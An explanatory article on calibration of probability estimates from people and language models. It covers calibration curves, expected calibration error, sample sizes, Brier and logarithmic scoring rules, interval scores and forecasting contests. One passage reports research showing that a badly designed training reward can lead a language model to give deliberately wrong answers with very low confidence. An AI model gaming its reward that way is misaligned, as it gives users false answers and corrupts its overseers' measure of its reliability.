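# Eliciting calibrated probability estimates from people and AI systems for open-ended judgments

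## What it means for a probability estimate to be calibrated

Calibration is how closely the probabilities that a person or machine assigns to claims match how often those claims turn out to be true. If a weather forecaster announces a 30% chance of rain on a hundred days and it rains on about thirty of them, the forecaster is calibrated at that level. The same standard applies to a doctor who puts the chance of an infection at 60%, and to a language model whose answer includes the words "90% sure".

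*Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) traces the idea to 1906, when W. Ernest Cooke, the Government Astronomer for Western Australia, wanted every weather prediction to include a single number for the forecaster's confidence in it. The paper also explains why calibration matters to decision makers. Suppose a patient has either condition A or condition B, and treatment A is the better choice whenever the probability of condition A is at least 40%. A doctor who says 45%, but whose record shows that 35% would have been the right figure, will wrongly choose treatment A.

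Calibration is easiest to study when a question has a yes-or-no answer that is soon known. But people often want experts, and now AI systems, to give free-form answers, long documents, or opinions on things that will never be tested. To judge whether a stated probability deserves trust in those cases, we first need to understand what calibration means in the simple yes-or-no case.

### Yes-or-no claims and ranges

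A probability, on the view from which Lichtenstein and colleagues start, is a degree of belief. The world holds no "correct" probability of rain tomorrow against which to compare it; tomorrow it will rain or it won't. What an observer can do is wait, note which claims proved true, and look at the record. A person is calibrated if, in the long run and for every probability *p* that the person uses,

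share of claims that are true, among claims at probability *p* = *p*.

Someone who assigns a probability of 80% to many claims is calibrated at that level if about 80% of them are true. If only 70% are true, the person is overconfident. If 95% are true, the person is underconfident. Below 50%, a person is overconfident when too many of the claims are true. For example, assigning 10% to a claim means assigning 90% to its being false, so if 20% of such claims are true, the person was 90% confident in judgments that were right only 80% of the time.

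For a quantity, such as tomorrow's highest temperature, a person can give a range. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) extends the definition of calibration to ranges, so 75% ranges are calibrated if, in the long run, 75% of them contain the true value. A 90% range usually runs from a value with a 5% chance that the truth lies below it to a value with a 5% chance that the truth lies above it. Out of 200 such ranges, about 180 should contain the true value, with about ten true values falling below their ranges and ten above. If 60 fall outside, the ranges are too narrow, a fault that psychologists call overprecision. However, a person who knows nothing about the quantities can still reach exactly 90% by making nine out of ten ranges wide enough to be sure of containing the true value and the other too narrow to contain it.

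### The calibration curve and calibration error

To draw a calibration curve, an experimenter collects many stated probabilities for claims whose truth is known, groups similar probabilities, and plots the share of claims that are true in each group against the group's average stated probability. If calibration is perfect, every point falls on the diagonal. The table shows invented results for one quiz player who judged 200 claims about geography and 200 about history.

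| Stated probability | Claims in each subject | True in geography | True in history |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 | 8 (20%) | 2 (5%) |
| 30% | 20 | 7 (35%) | 4 (20%) |
| 50% | 20 | 10 (50%) | 10 (50%) |
| 70% | 60 | 39 (65%) | 48 (80%) |
| 90% | 60 | 48 (80%) | 57 (95%) |

In geography, the share of claims that are true rises from 20% to 80% as the stated probability rises from 10% to 90%. This curve is flatter than the diagonal, which indicates overconfidence. The history curve is steeper than the diagonal, which indicates underconfidence. The player knew enough to give probabilities closer to 0% and 100%. A curve that lies entirely below the diagonal shows that the person gives every claim too high a probability. A forecaster who would rather predict rain wrongly than miss a storm could produce such a curve.

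A single number often stands in for the curve. Calibration error, which machine-learning papers call expected calibration error or ECE, is the average gap between stated probability and share true. Each group counts in proportion to its size, as in the definition in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026):

ECE = Σ (*n*ₖ / *N*) × |*s*ₖ − *p*ₖ|

*N* is the number of judgments, *n*ₖ is the number in group *k*, *p*ₖ is their average stated probability, and *s*ₖ is the share of them that were true. For geography the sum is (40 × 10 + 20 × 5 + 20 × 0 + 60 × 5 + 60 × 10) / 200, or 7 percentage points, and for history it is 6.5.

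ECE has no sign, so it cannot distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) therefore also reports the average stated probability minus the share of correct answers, on a test where people pick an answer and then say how likely it is to be right. If each 10% claim is counted as a 90% bet on its opposite, and each 30% claim as a 70% bet, the quiz player's average stated probability was 78% in both subjects. The player was right 71% of the time in geography and 84.5% in history, which means overconfidence of 7 points in geography and underconfidence of 6.5 points in history. For calibration itself, the paper averages the squared gaps, which gives large errors more weight and fits the decomposition of the Brier score, a measure of overall forecasting performance.

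Grouping estimates can hide errors because overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel within a group, as *Calibrate* (2022), a paper on software for inspecting such curves, notes. Suppose nine of ten claims at 81% are true, and eight of ten claims at 89% are true. If all twenty are in one group, the average stated probability and the share true are both 85%, which hides a nine-point error in each direction. The analyst chooses the number of groups, and changing it changes the result. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) favors "estimated" as the meaning of the E in ECE, a useful reminder that the figure comes from a sample.

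### Accuracy and discrimination

Calibration does not require high accuracy, where accuracy is the share of answers that are right. A contestant who gets one answer in five right and gives each answer a 20% chance of being right is perfectly calibrated, while a contestant who gets 95% right but always says 70% is miscalibrated.

Discrimination is the separate ability to give higher probabilities to true claims than to false ones. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) assesses it with a curve that depends only on the order of the forecasts, so rescaling them without changing their order leaves the curve unchanged. Someone who gives 51% to every true claim and 49% to every false one discriminates perfectly but is badly underconfident. Such miscalibration is easy to correct. If the claims a forecaster gave 30% have turned out to be true 20% of the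 time, the user can read the forecaster's 30% as 20%. With enough past cases, the user can correct every probability level this way, but these corrections cannot add discrimination that the forecasts lack.

A forecaster who always states the base rate, the overall share of claims that are true, can be calibrated without being informative. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell wet days from dry ones. Lichtenstein and colleagues describe this result as "excellent calibration but no information", and they worry that people in training for calibration might drift toward it. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) point out a similar problem for language models in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*. When a model's confidence scores collapse into a narrow band close to its average accuracy,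 expected calibration error (ECE) can be low even though the scores no longer separate good answers from bad.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) uses a papal election to show that a better-calibrated forecast can be less useful. A forecaster who gives each of 100 cardinals a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated, since one of them becomes pope. A second forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and about 0.5% to each of the other 95. The second forecast is more useful, but its calibration is worse because one in five of its 10% claims came true, rather than one in ten. The example is a little unfair to calibration because it uses only one conclave. If such front-runners together win about half of all conclaves, the second forecaster is very nearly calibrated in the long run, but a single election can't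 show this.

### Why calibration belongs to a set of judgments

If a person gives a claim a 70% probability and it proves false, that doesn't show the person is poorly calibrated, because about three in ten such claims should be false. A single outcome can prove an estimate wrong only if the estimate was 0% or 100%. Other estimates have to be judged over many claims. In an example from Lichtenstein and colleagues, a judge gives 70% to 10,000 unrelated claims and only 25 are true, so the judge is badly calibrated. *The calibration question* (1984) therefore treats good calibration as a feature of an assessor's entire body of opinion, not of an opinion about any one event.

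Whether estimates look calibrated depends on which set of claims is checked. The quiz player was overconfident in one subject and underconfident in the other, but pooling the two subjects hides most of the error. Of the 120 claims at 90%, 105 were true, or 87.5%; of the 120 at 70%, 87 were true, or 72.5%. Calibration error over all 400 claims falls to 2.25 points. *QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores* (Manggala, Mastakouri and colleagues, 2024) gives a hypothetical example of the same problem, in which a language model gives 80% to every answer. The answers are right 80% of the time overall, but 65% of the time in one group of questions and 95% in the other. A user who asks only questions from the first group sees 80% confidence on answers that are right only 65% of the time. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) describes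 a hypothetical model that is overconfident about citations to academic papers and underconfident about the capitals of US states. Such a model could still be perfectly calibrated overall. The paper's remedy is to require calibration within many overlapping groups at once.

A set of questions can be divided by difficulty as well as by subject. Someone who is overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones will look calibrated on some mix of the two. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff therefore decline to call one group of people "better calibrated" than another without first asking how hard the test was.

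Dawid's test is more general. An examiner may choose any subset of days and compare the average forecast with the share of days on which it rained, as long as the choice of each day doesn't depend on whether it rained that day. Otherwise, the examiner could make even a good forecaster look miscalibrated by selecting only dry days. This test can show what is wrong with always forecasting 30%. If it rains on half of the days that follow a rainy day and on about 21% of the days that follow a dry one, that forecast is calibrated over the whole year but 20 points too low on days after rain. Poor discrimination is therefore poor calibration on subsets that a better-informed forecaster could have told apart. There is a limit to how finely an examiner can divide the forecasts, because the subsets hold too few judgments to show anything long before they shrink to a single claim.

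### How many judgments a test needs

Suppose someone states 80% for each of a series of unrelated claims, and we suspect that only 70% of such claims are true in the long run. Out of ten claims, we would expect eight to be true if the person is calibrated and seven if our suspicion is right. But a perfectly calibrated person would get seven or fewer about 32% of the time, so ten claims are too few to tell the two cases apart.

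For larger numbers of judgments, the standard error gives the typical distance between the share in a sample and the long-run share. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends it for tests of language models. For a share *s* among *n* independent judgments, it equals √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*), and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side. At *s* = 0.8, the standard error is 0.4/√*n*. A result of 70% therefore lies outside the interval around 80% only if 1.96 × 0.4/√*n* is less than 0.10, which requires at least 62 judgments.

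Even 62 is too few for a dependable test. If the long-run share really is 70%, the sample will come out above 70% about half the time, and the test will then miss the fault. To detect it in four cases out of five, the cut-off has to lie 0.84 standard errors above 70%, where the standard error is 0.458/√*n*. The condition becomes

(1.96 × 0.4 + 0.84 × 0.458)/√*n* ≤ 0.10,

and *n* comes to about 137. That is for one level of probability. A person who uses five levels needs several hundred claims, which bears out a warning by Lichtenstein and colleagues. They simulated an assessor who says 20% where 35% would be right and 80% where 70% would be right, and estimated that on a 100-item test such a person could look perfectly calibrated as often as half the time.

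Small samples also inflate calibration error, because chance gaps in either direction add to it. A perfectly calibrated person with the quiz player's spread of 200 stated probabilities would still have a calibration error of about 5 points on average, so the 7-point error in geography is weaker evidence of miscalibration than it first appears.

These figures assume that the claims are unrelated. Suppose all hundred of a person's 80% claims are about what the next government will do, and all of them will come true if one party wins the election and fail if it loses. The person will get either all hundred right or none, and either result amounts to a single observation. Miller makes the same point about test questions in groups, where a group with perfectly correlated results counts as a single question. Paleka and colleagues give the realistic example that, in September 2024, many questions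 about American politics and economics in 2025, such as whether the government would resume collecting student loan payments, depended in part on who won the presidential election.

Partial dependence does more harm than intuition suggests. If every pair of outcomes has correlation ρ, the number of independent judgments to which *n* judgments are equivalent is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) gives this formula for repeated answers from one language model, and survey statisticians use it for people sampled in clusters. With ρ = 0.1, a hundred questions provide as much information as about nine independent ones, and a thousand provide as much as 9.9. The limit is 1/ρ, or ten, so the 137 from the earlier calculation cannot be reached. The solution is to find claims with different causes, since adding more of the same sort barely helps. Published comparisons do not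 always allow for this. The significance tests in *ForecastBench* (2024), a benchmark of AI forecasting, treat the questions as independent. Its developers acknowledge that this may overstate the certainty of the differences between models, though they expect the variety of their questions to limit the problem.

### Three kinds of open-ended judgment

A judgment is open-ended if the person or machine does not choose it from a fixed list. More of the approach described above works for some open-ended judgments than for others.

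Lichtenstein and colleagues use the free-answer question "What is absinthe?" A person writes "a liqueur" and adds the probability that this is correct. That probability can range from 0 to 100%, whereas the probability for an answer chosen from two options starts at 50%, because a blind guess is right half the time. The marker needs a rule for answers in other words, such as "a green spirit made with wormwood". With such a rule, "this answer is correct" is a yes-or-no claim like any other.

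When a long text makes many claims, a single probability that they are all true is nearly useless to a reader who wants to know which sentences to trust. Suppose a two-page life of a minor composer contains forty statements of fact, each with an independent 95% chance of being true. The chance that all forty are true is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%. Giving separate probabilities requires someone to divide the text into claims and check each one. Errors in those claims will also share causes. For example, a writer who has confused two composers of the same name can get a dozen claims wrong at once. A long text doesn't always need several probabilities, however. Müller and colleagues study answers that run to thousands of words of reasoning, but they mark only the final result, so for calibration each counts as a single free answer.

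Some judgments can't be checked against any outcome. Suppose a historian gives 70% to the claim that a general European war would have broken out by 1920 even if the assassination at Sarajevo had failed. The 70% expresses a degree of belief as well as any other probability does. But plotting a calibration curve requires counting how many claims at each probability level are true, and nobody can do that for claims like this one. The historian may have an excellent record on questions that did have answers. How much that record supports the 70% is disputed, because it depends on whether calibration carries over to a very different kind of judgment.

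### Language models, token probabilities and reinforcement learning

A language model is a program that takes text and computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The program selects one token, usually at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers first train the model on a very large body of writing, adjusting its internal numbers to give a higher probability to the token that came next.

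After "The capital of Australia is", a model might assign token probabilities of 80% to "Canberra" and 15% to "Sydney". When the whole answer is a single token, such as a letter in a multiple-choice test, its token probability can serve as a confidence estimate. In free text, "Canberra", "It is Canberra" and "That would be Canberra" divide the probability among them, so any one of them can have a low probability even when the fact is not in doubt. Two common alternatives are to ask the model to write out a probability (stated confidence), or to run the same question many times and count how many of the answers mean the same thing (sampling agreement).

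In reinforcement learning, a further stage of training, the model produces an answer and a procedure scores it, for instance by comparing it with a known solution or by using human ratings. The training algorithm then adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. If the reward depends only on whether the answer is correct, the probability the model states has no effect on the reward. To train calibration, developers need a reward that depends on both the stated probability and the outcome.

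## Scoring rules that reward honest probabilities

A reward that depends on both the stated probability and the outcome can still lead people to state a probability they don't believe. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau worried about this in the 1940s. Forecasters often found it easier to work out which forecast would score well than to predict the weather, so they reported something other than what they expected. Brier's 1950 paper, *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, called this "hedging" or "playing the system" and proposed a score for probabilities that would give forecasters no reason to do it.

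A scoring rule turns a stated probability and an outcome into a number, here a loss, so lower is better. Suppose a person believes a claim with probability *p* but reports *q*. Their expected loss is *p* times the loss if the claim is true, plus (1 − *p*) times the loss if it is false. The rule is proper if reporting *q* = *p* minimizes this expected loss, and strictly proper if every other report gives a higher one. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005; journal version 2007) gives the general theory and traces the idea back to 1952.

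### Why the Brier score is proper

For a single claim, the Brier score is (1 − *q*)² if the claim is true and *q*² if it is false. Brier's own formula adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", which doubles the result. The expected loss is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p* − 2*pq* + *q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

The reported probability *q* appears only in the last term, which is zero when *q* = *p* and positive otherwise, so the Brier score is strictly proper. The first term is the expected loss that remains even when the report is honest. Someone who gives a claim a 0.7 probability of being true expects to lose 0.21 by reporting 0.7, 0.25 by reporting 0.9, and 0.30 by reporting 1.

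The absolute error, which is the plain distance between report and outcome, looks just as reasonable but is not proper. Its expected value is

*p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q* = *p* + *q*(1 − 2*p*).

Suppose a scoring rule penalizes forecasters by the absolute difference between their reported probability *q* and the outcome, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Someone who believes the claim has a 0.7 probability of being true then expects a penalty of 0.7 − 0.4*q*. The expected penalty is 0.42 for an honest report of 0.7, but only 0.30 for a report of 1. Under this rule, anyone who believes a claim is more likely than not does best to report certainty.

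Gneiting and Raftery found the same effect in about 16,000 real two-day forecasts of sea-level pressure in the Pacific Northwest, each based on five runs of a weather model. The five runs agreed with one another more closely than their accuracy justified, so the forecast spread needed widening. Four proper rules gave their best scores when the spread was multiplied by between 1.6 and 2.4. The linear score, which rewards a forecast by the probability density it gave to the observed pressure, was best when the spread was multiplied by 0.05. A forecasting office that tuned its system on the linear score would therefore have issued near-certain forecasts. For yes-or-no claims, the linear score is one minus the absolute error.

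Scoring by accuracy is a milder case, in which an honest 70% and an exaggerated 99% earn the same credit because any report above 50% counts as a "yes". *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) says that accuracy is not a proper scoring rule. Gneiting and Raftery class it as proper but not strictly proper, because no report has a higher expected score than the honest one, but other reports often have the same expected score.

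There are infinitely many strictly proper rules. The statistician Leonard Savage described how to build them in 1971, and *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) credits McCarthy with an earlier general result from 1956. Any smooth arch over the line from 0 to 1 gives such a rule. When a person reports a probability *q*, the tangent to the arch at *q* determines their loss. The tangent's height at 1 is the loss if the claim is true, and its height at 0 is the loss if the claim is false. A person who believes *p* expects a loss equal to the tangent's height at *p*. The tangent lies above the arch everywhere except at *q*, so the person minimizes their expected loss only by reporting *p*. The arch *p*(1 − *p*) gives the Brier score.

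### The logarithmic score and confident mistakes

The other widely used rule is the logarithmic score. Its loss is the negative natural log of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, which is −ln *q* for a true claim and −ln(1 − *q*) for a false one. The expected loss, −*p* ln *q* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*), has slope −*p*/*q* + (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*), which is negative below *q* = *p* and positive above it, so this rule is also strictly proper. The two rules penalize confident mistakes very differently.

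| Probability given to a false claim | Brier loss | Logarithmic loss |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 99.9% | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 100% | 1 | infinite |

Raising the probability given to a false claim from 99% to 99.9% barely increases the Brier penalty but adds 2.3 to the logarithmic penalty, using natural logarithms. Each further tenfold cut in the probability left for the claim being false adds another 2.3.

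The Brier and logarithmic scores also differ when there are three or more possible outcomes. The logarithmic score depends only on the probability given to the outcome that happened, while the Brier score also depends on how the forecaster divided the rest. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, gives the example of a football match between Brazil and Ghana. One person gives 50% to a Brazilian win, 30% to a draw and 20% to a loss, and another gives 55%, 45% and 0%. If Brazil wins, the second person gets the better logarithmic score, but the first gets the better Brier score despite having given the win less probability. The two scores can't disagree in this way on yes-or-no claims.

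Which penalty is better depends on the decisions people will make with the probabilities. The doctor in the earlier example should choose treatment A at any probability of 40% or more. A town might evacuate at a 1% chance of a flood. For a threshold *c*, we can give the forecaster a penalty of *c* whenever the report leads someone to act on a false claim, and 1 − *c* whenever it leads someone to ignore a true one. Honest reporting minimizes the expected penalty at each threshold, and therefore also for any weighted sum over thresholds. Gneiting and Raftery discuss a 1989 theorem by Mark Schervish that shows the converse, that under mild conditions every proper rule for yes-or-no claims is a sum of this kind.

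The Brier score gives all thresholds equal weight. If that weight is 2, the penalties for a false claim reported at *q* add up to ∫₀^*q* 2*c* d*c* = *q*², which is the claim's Brier loss. The logarithmic score uses the weight 1/(*c*(1 − *c*)), which, as *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) points out, grows without bound near 0 and 1. It therefore suits decisions that depend on very small probabilities. Suppose an engineer believes that a dam has a 1% chance of failing but reports 0.01%. This raises the engineer's expected Brier loss by only 1%, but the expected logarithmic loss by about 65%.

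The logarithmic score's infinite penalty can also match the real loss, as in MacKay's example of a gambler who stakes everything on the wrong outcome and can no longer play. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* recommends this score when avoiding catastrophic false confidence matters most.

The same property is a problem when summarizing a long record. One report of 100% on a claim that turns out false makes the average loss infinite, even if the report was a typo and the other 999 forecasts were good. This matters in practice for AI agents because their confidence can be very close to 0 or 1. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) therefore clips every report to the range from 0.000001 to 0.999999 before taking logarithms, which caps the loss at 13.8. It also reports the Brier score, which needs no cap.

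Capping the penalty for a wrong forecast can make a scoring rule improper. *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training language models to forecast, considers a rule that leaves the reports unchanged but treats the probability of whatever happened as at least 0.001. Under this rule, a forecaster who is 99.95% sure does better by reporting 100%, because the penalty for being wrong is the same and the score for being right is slightly higher. Moving the reports themselves into a narrower range avoids this problem, since 99.9999% and 100% then earn identical scores and a forecaster can never expect to score better by misreporting.

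Some tasks call for a rule that penalizes missed events and false alarms differently. MacKay describes a proper rule for earthquakes that pays the forecaster 1 − *q* each period and adds ln *q* if an earthquake occurs. A forecaster who says one in a million keeps almost the full payment in a quiet period but loses 13.8 in an earthquake. Raising the forecast to one in ten reduces the payment in every quiet period by about a tenth and cuts the loss in an earthquake to 2.3. Forecasters maximize their expected score by reporting the probability they believe.

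### Splitting the Brier score

A Brier score mixes several things together. A forecaster may score badly because of poor calibration, poor discrimination, or simply because the questions were hard. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to separate them. As before, *n*ₖ of the *N* forecasts are in group *k*, where the stated probability is *p*ₖ and the share of claims that were true is *s*ₖ. If *s* is the share true overall, then

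Brier score = Σ(*n*ₖ/*N*)(*p*ₖ − *s*ₖ)² − Σ(*n*ₖ/*N*)(*s*ₖ − *s*)² + *s*(1 − *s*).

The first term measures miscalibration. The second measures discrimination, which meteorologists call resolution, and is subtracted because more of it improves the score. The third is the uncertainty in the base rate, which no forecaster can change.

Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives an easier way to understand the score's miscalibration and discrimination terms. Siegert replaces each forecast with the share of claims in its group that were true, then scores the corrected forecasts. The miscalibration term is how much this correction improves the score. The discrimination term is how much better the corrected forecasts score than always stating the base rate.

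Suppose it rains on 30 of 100 days. Forecaster A gives a 30% chance of rain every day. Forecaster B says 80% on 30 days, of which 21 are rainy, and 10% on the other 70, of which 9 are rainy. B is overconfident at 80%, since it rained on 70% of those days, and a little too low at 10%, since it rained on about 13% of those.

A's score is (30 × 0.7² + 70 × 0.3²)/100 = 0.21. For B, the 80% days contribute 21 × 0.2² + 9 × 0.8² = 6.6 and the 10% days contribute 9 × 0.9² + 61 × 0.1² = 7.9, so B's score is 14.5/100 = 0.145.

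| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration (added) | 0 | 0.0036 |
| Discrimination (subtracted) | 0 | 0.0686 |
| Base-rate uncertainty (added) | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.145 |

A's calibration error is zero and B's is 5 percentage points, yet B's forecasts are much more useful. B's discrimination improves its score about nineteen times as much as its miscalibration worsens it. Brier made a similar comparison using ten actual forecasts, three for rainy occasions and seven for dry ones. On his scale, which doubles the scores, the forecasts scored 0.19, compared with 0.42 for a constant forecast of 30%.

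The quiz player from the previous section had calibration errors of 7 points in geography and 6.5 in history, but Brier scores of 0.202 and 0.118. Miscalibration accounts for only about 0.006 of the geography score and 0.005 of the history score. Nearly all of the difference comes from discrimination, which was 0.050 in geography and 0.126 in history. A good Brier score is therefore weak evidence of good calibration, and assessing calibration requires looking at the miscalibration term separately.

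The base-rate term makes it risky to compare scores from different sets of questions. Someone who always states the base rate scores 0.25 in a town where it rains on half of all days and 0.09 where it rains on one day in ten, with no skill in either place. Meteorologists often correct for this with a skill score, the fraction by which a forecaster's score improves on that of a reference forecast. With A as the reference, B's skill score is 31%. However, Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying rule is proper. If the reference depends on the observed base rate, the same forecasting error counts for more in some outcomes than in others, and forecasters can improve their expected skill score by adjusting their stated probabilities to allow for that. Murphy showed that for the Brier skill score this gain becomes negligible as the number of independent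 forecasts grows.

The split also depends on how the forecasts are grouped. Siegert notes that if a forecaster almost never repeats a number, analysts must group similar forecasts, and the three terms then no longer add up exactly to the score. Very small groups are a bigger problem because they make both miscalibration and discrimination come out too large. With one forecast per group, the share of events that happened is 0% or 100% in every group, so the "corrected" forecasts look perfect.

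### Ranges and whole distributions

Counting how often a forecaster's ranges contain the truth is not enough, because a mix of very wide and very narrow ranges can pass that test without any knowledge. The interval score prevents this by charging for width as well as for misses. For a range from *l* to *u* that should contain the true value *x* with probability 1 − α, the loss in Gneiting and Raftery's formula is

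(*u* − *l*) + (2/α) × (the distance by which *x* falls outside the range).

For a 90% range, α is 0.1 and the multiplier is 20. Suppose a forecaster's 90% range for tomorrow's high is 18 to 26 degrees, and the temperature reaches 29. The loss is 8 for the width plus 20 × 3 for the miss, or 68. A wider range of 15 to 30 would have had a loss of 15. If the high had been 22, the loss would have been 8 for the narrow range and still 15 for the wide one.

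The multiplier of 20 makes the rule proper. Lowering the top of the range by a tenth of a degree reduces the width by 0.1, but adds 2 to the penalty whenever the temperature is above the range. Lowering it is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of a temperature above the range is below one in twenty, or 5%. The forecaster does best to set the top at the point with a 5% chance of a higher temperature and, by the same argument, the bottom at the point with a 5% chance of a lower one.

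Gneiting and Raftery compared three methods of producing 95% ranges for an artificial series of numbers whose variability changed over time. Over 100,000 forecasts, all three methods' ranges contained the truth about 95% of the time, so checking coverage alone would have rated them about equal. Ranges based on the true uncertainty at each step had the lowest average loss, 9.55, and an average width of 4.00. The narrowest ranges, averaging 3.79, came from a method that shrank its range to a single point when the uncertainty was greatest, and its loss was 10.64. The third method did not account for the changes in variability and had a loss of 16.09.

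The continuous ranked probability score extends the Brier score to a whole probability distribution. For every possible value *y*, the distribution implies a probability that the quantity will be at most *y*. The score integrates the Brier loss for these yes-or-no claims over all values of *y*. A forecast that puts most of its probability near the true value scores better than one that puts it far away. If the forecaster names a single number with certainty, the score is the absolute error.

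### What a proper rule assumes

The proof that a scoring rule is proper assumes that a person cares only about maximizing their expected score. In *Estimating Subjective Probabilities*, Andersen, Fountain and colleagues (2010) note that theorists themselves stress the strong extra assumptions needed to infer people's beliefs from their reports.

One assumption is that people try to maximize their expected payment. Suppose a bank pays an analyst $100 minus $100 times the Brier loss. An analyst who believes a claim is 70% likely and reports 70% receives $91 if it is true and $51 if it is false. Reports closer to 50% narrow that gap, which appeals to people who dislike risk. If the analyst values money by its square root, a common textbook model of risk aversion, the best report is about 65%. MacKay points out that a weather forecaster's bonus also has to be proportional to the score, because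 a bonus for passing a threshold can reward exaggeration or caution. One remedy for risk aversion is to pay in lottery tickets, so that a better score means a higher chance of one fixed prize. Because there are only two possible results, anyone who prefers winning to losing wants the highest chance of winning.

Even with the right payment, the incentive to be exact is weak. A false report raises the expected loss by (*q* − *p*)², so with $100 at stake, an analyst who believes 70% but reports 80% loses an expected $1. The analyst may well accept that loss to look decisive in front of a manager. The incentive to learn more is stronger. Information that will move a belief from 50% to either 10% or 90% cuts the expected loss from 0.25 to 0.09, which is worth $16 at the same stakes.

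Someone must also determine whether the claim is true, and the forecaster must be unable to affect the outcome. A project manager who gives a 70% chance of finishing on time expects a Brier loss of 0.21. The manager can reduce that loss to zero by reporting 0% and then making sure the project is late. A similar problem can arise when a scoring rule is used as a training reward for a language model that answers a question and then states the probability that its answer is right. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) explain in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* that a poorly designed reward can make a deliberately wrong answer with very low confidence the better choice.

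### Prizes for first place

Most forecasting competitions rank the entrants and reward those at the top instead of paying everyone by score, which changes the best strategy even if the ranking uses a proper scoring rule. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) give a simple example in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*. One forecaster believes an event has a probability of 0.8, and her only rival believes it is 0.9. If both report honestly, she wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports 0.95 instead, her expected Brier score gets worse, but she wins if the event happens, which she thinks has an 80% chance.

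Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, show that forecasters who want to beat a rival should typically report probabilities closer to 0 or 1 than they believe. They note that this can make well-calibrated people appear overconfident. Overconfidence in contest forecasts may therefore be due more to the prize than to the entrants' beliefs.

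Some contestants submit the forecasts most likely to place well rather than their honest probabilities. Witkowski and colleagues quote Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest on Kaggle, a data science competition website, to predict American college basketball games. Landgraf modeled both the games and the other contestants' likely entries, then searched for the submission with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

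People in the lead have the opposite incentive. MacKay, who was ahead near the end of a World Cup contest in his mathematics department, switched to more cautious probabilities than he had calculated. He suggests collecting all forecasts before the first match, which stops contestants from reacting to the standings. This can't fully solve the problem, because the two forecasters in the 0.8 and 0.9 example also report in advance.

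Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024), in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, prove that misreporting probabilities can improve a forecaster's chance of winning a contest even when it has many questions. In one of their cases, an expert knows that one side of each event has a 90% chance, while the rivals know nothing and say 50%. With 32 or more events, the expert is more likely to finish first by saying 70% than by saying 90%. A report of 90% on every event beats a constant 50% only if more than 70% of the favored sides win, whereas a report of 70% needs only more than 60%. The gain is tiny, because with 32 events the honest expert would already win more than 99.9% of the time against rivals who all say 50%. But an expert who cares only about winning still has reason to say 70%, which gives the organizer forecasts that are 20 points too low. Monroe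 and colleagues also find a case in which two contestants are roughly honest, because each has a chance of winning and is unsure enough about what the other will report.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest that picks its winner without randomness can always make honesty strictly best. They propose a lottery in which each contestant starts with an equal chance, which then rises or falls with the gap between that contestant's score and the average score of the others. In the example with two forecasters, honest reports give the first one a 48.5% chance of the prize if the event happens and 58.5% if it doesn't, or 50.5% by her own beliefs. Reporting 0.95 would lower that to 49.4%. Honesty now gives her the best chance of winning, but with a single event the result still depends mostly on luck. For many events, the organizer can hold a separate lottery on each and give the prize to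 whoever wins the most. As events are added, the chance that the best forecaster wins approaches 100%. This version is guaranteed to reward honesty only if contestants believe that the events are independent, which would rule out a set of questions that all depend on the same election.

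## Ways of asking people for probabilities

A proper scoring rule gives people a reason to report what they believe, but it doesn't help them turn a vague feeling into a number. The form of the question can help with that, and different forms lead the same person to different numbers.

### Claims, ranges and separate bounds

Suppose we want someone to forecast the high temperature in Pittsburgh one month from now. We can fix a claim, such as that the high will pass 70°F, and ask for its probability. We can fix the probability and ask for a range that the person is 90% sure will contain the high. We can ask for the two ends of that range separately, first the temperature that the high has a 5% chance of falling below, then the one it has a 5% chance of exceeding. Or we can divide the possible temperatures into bins, such as 60–69°F and 70–79°F, and ask for the probability of each.

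People's answers vary with how the question is asked, which wouldn't happen if their beliefs were complete and consistent. Soll and Klayman (2004) found far more overconfidence when people gave ranges than when they chose between two possible answers. Some ranges were only 40% as wide as good calibration required. Asking for the two ends separately helps somewhat. An essay co-written by Matthew Mandelkern cites an experiment in which people's 80% ranges contained the true value 39% of the time when they gave the whole range at once and 57% when they gave each end separately. According to *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (2020), Soll and Klayman attribute the improvement to people drawing on more evidence when they have to produce two estimates.

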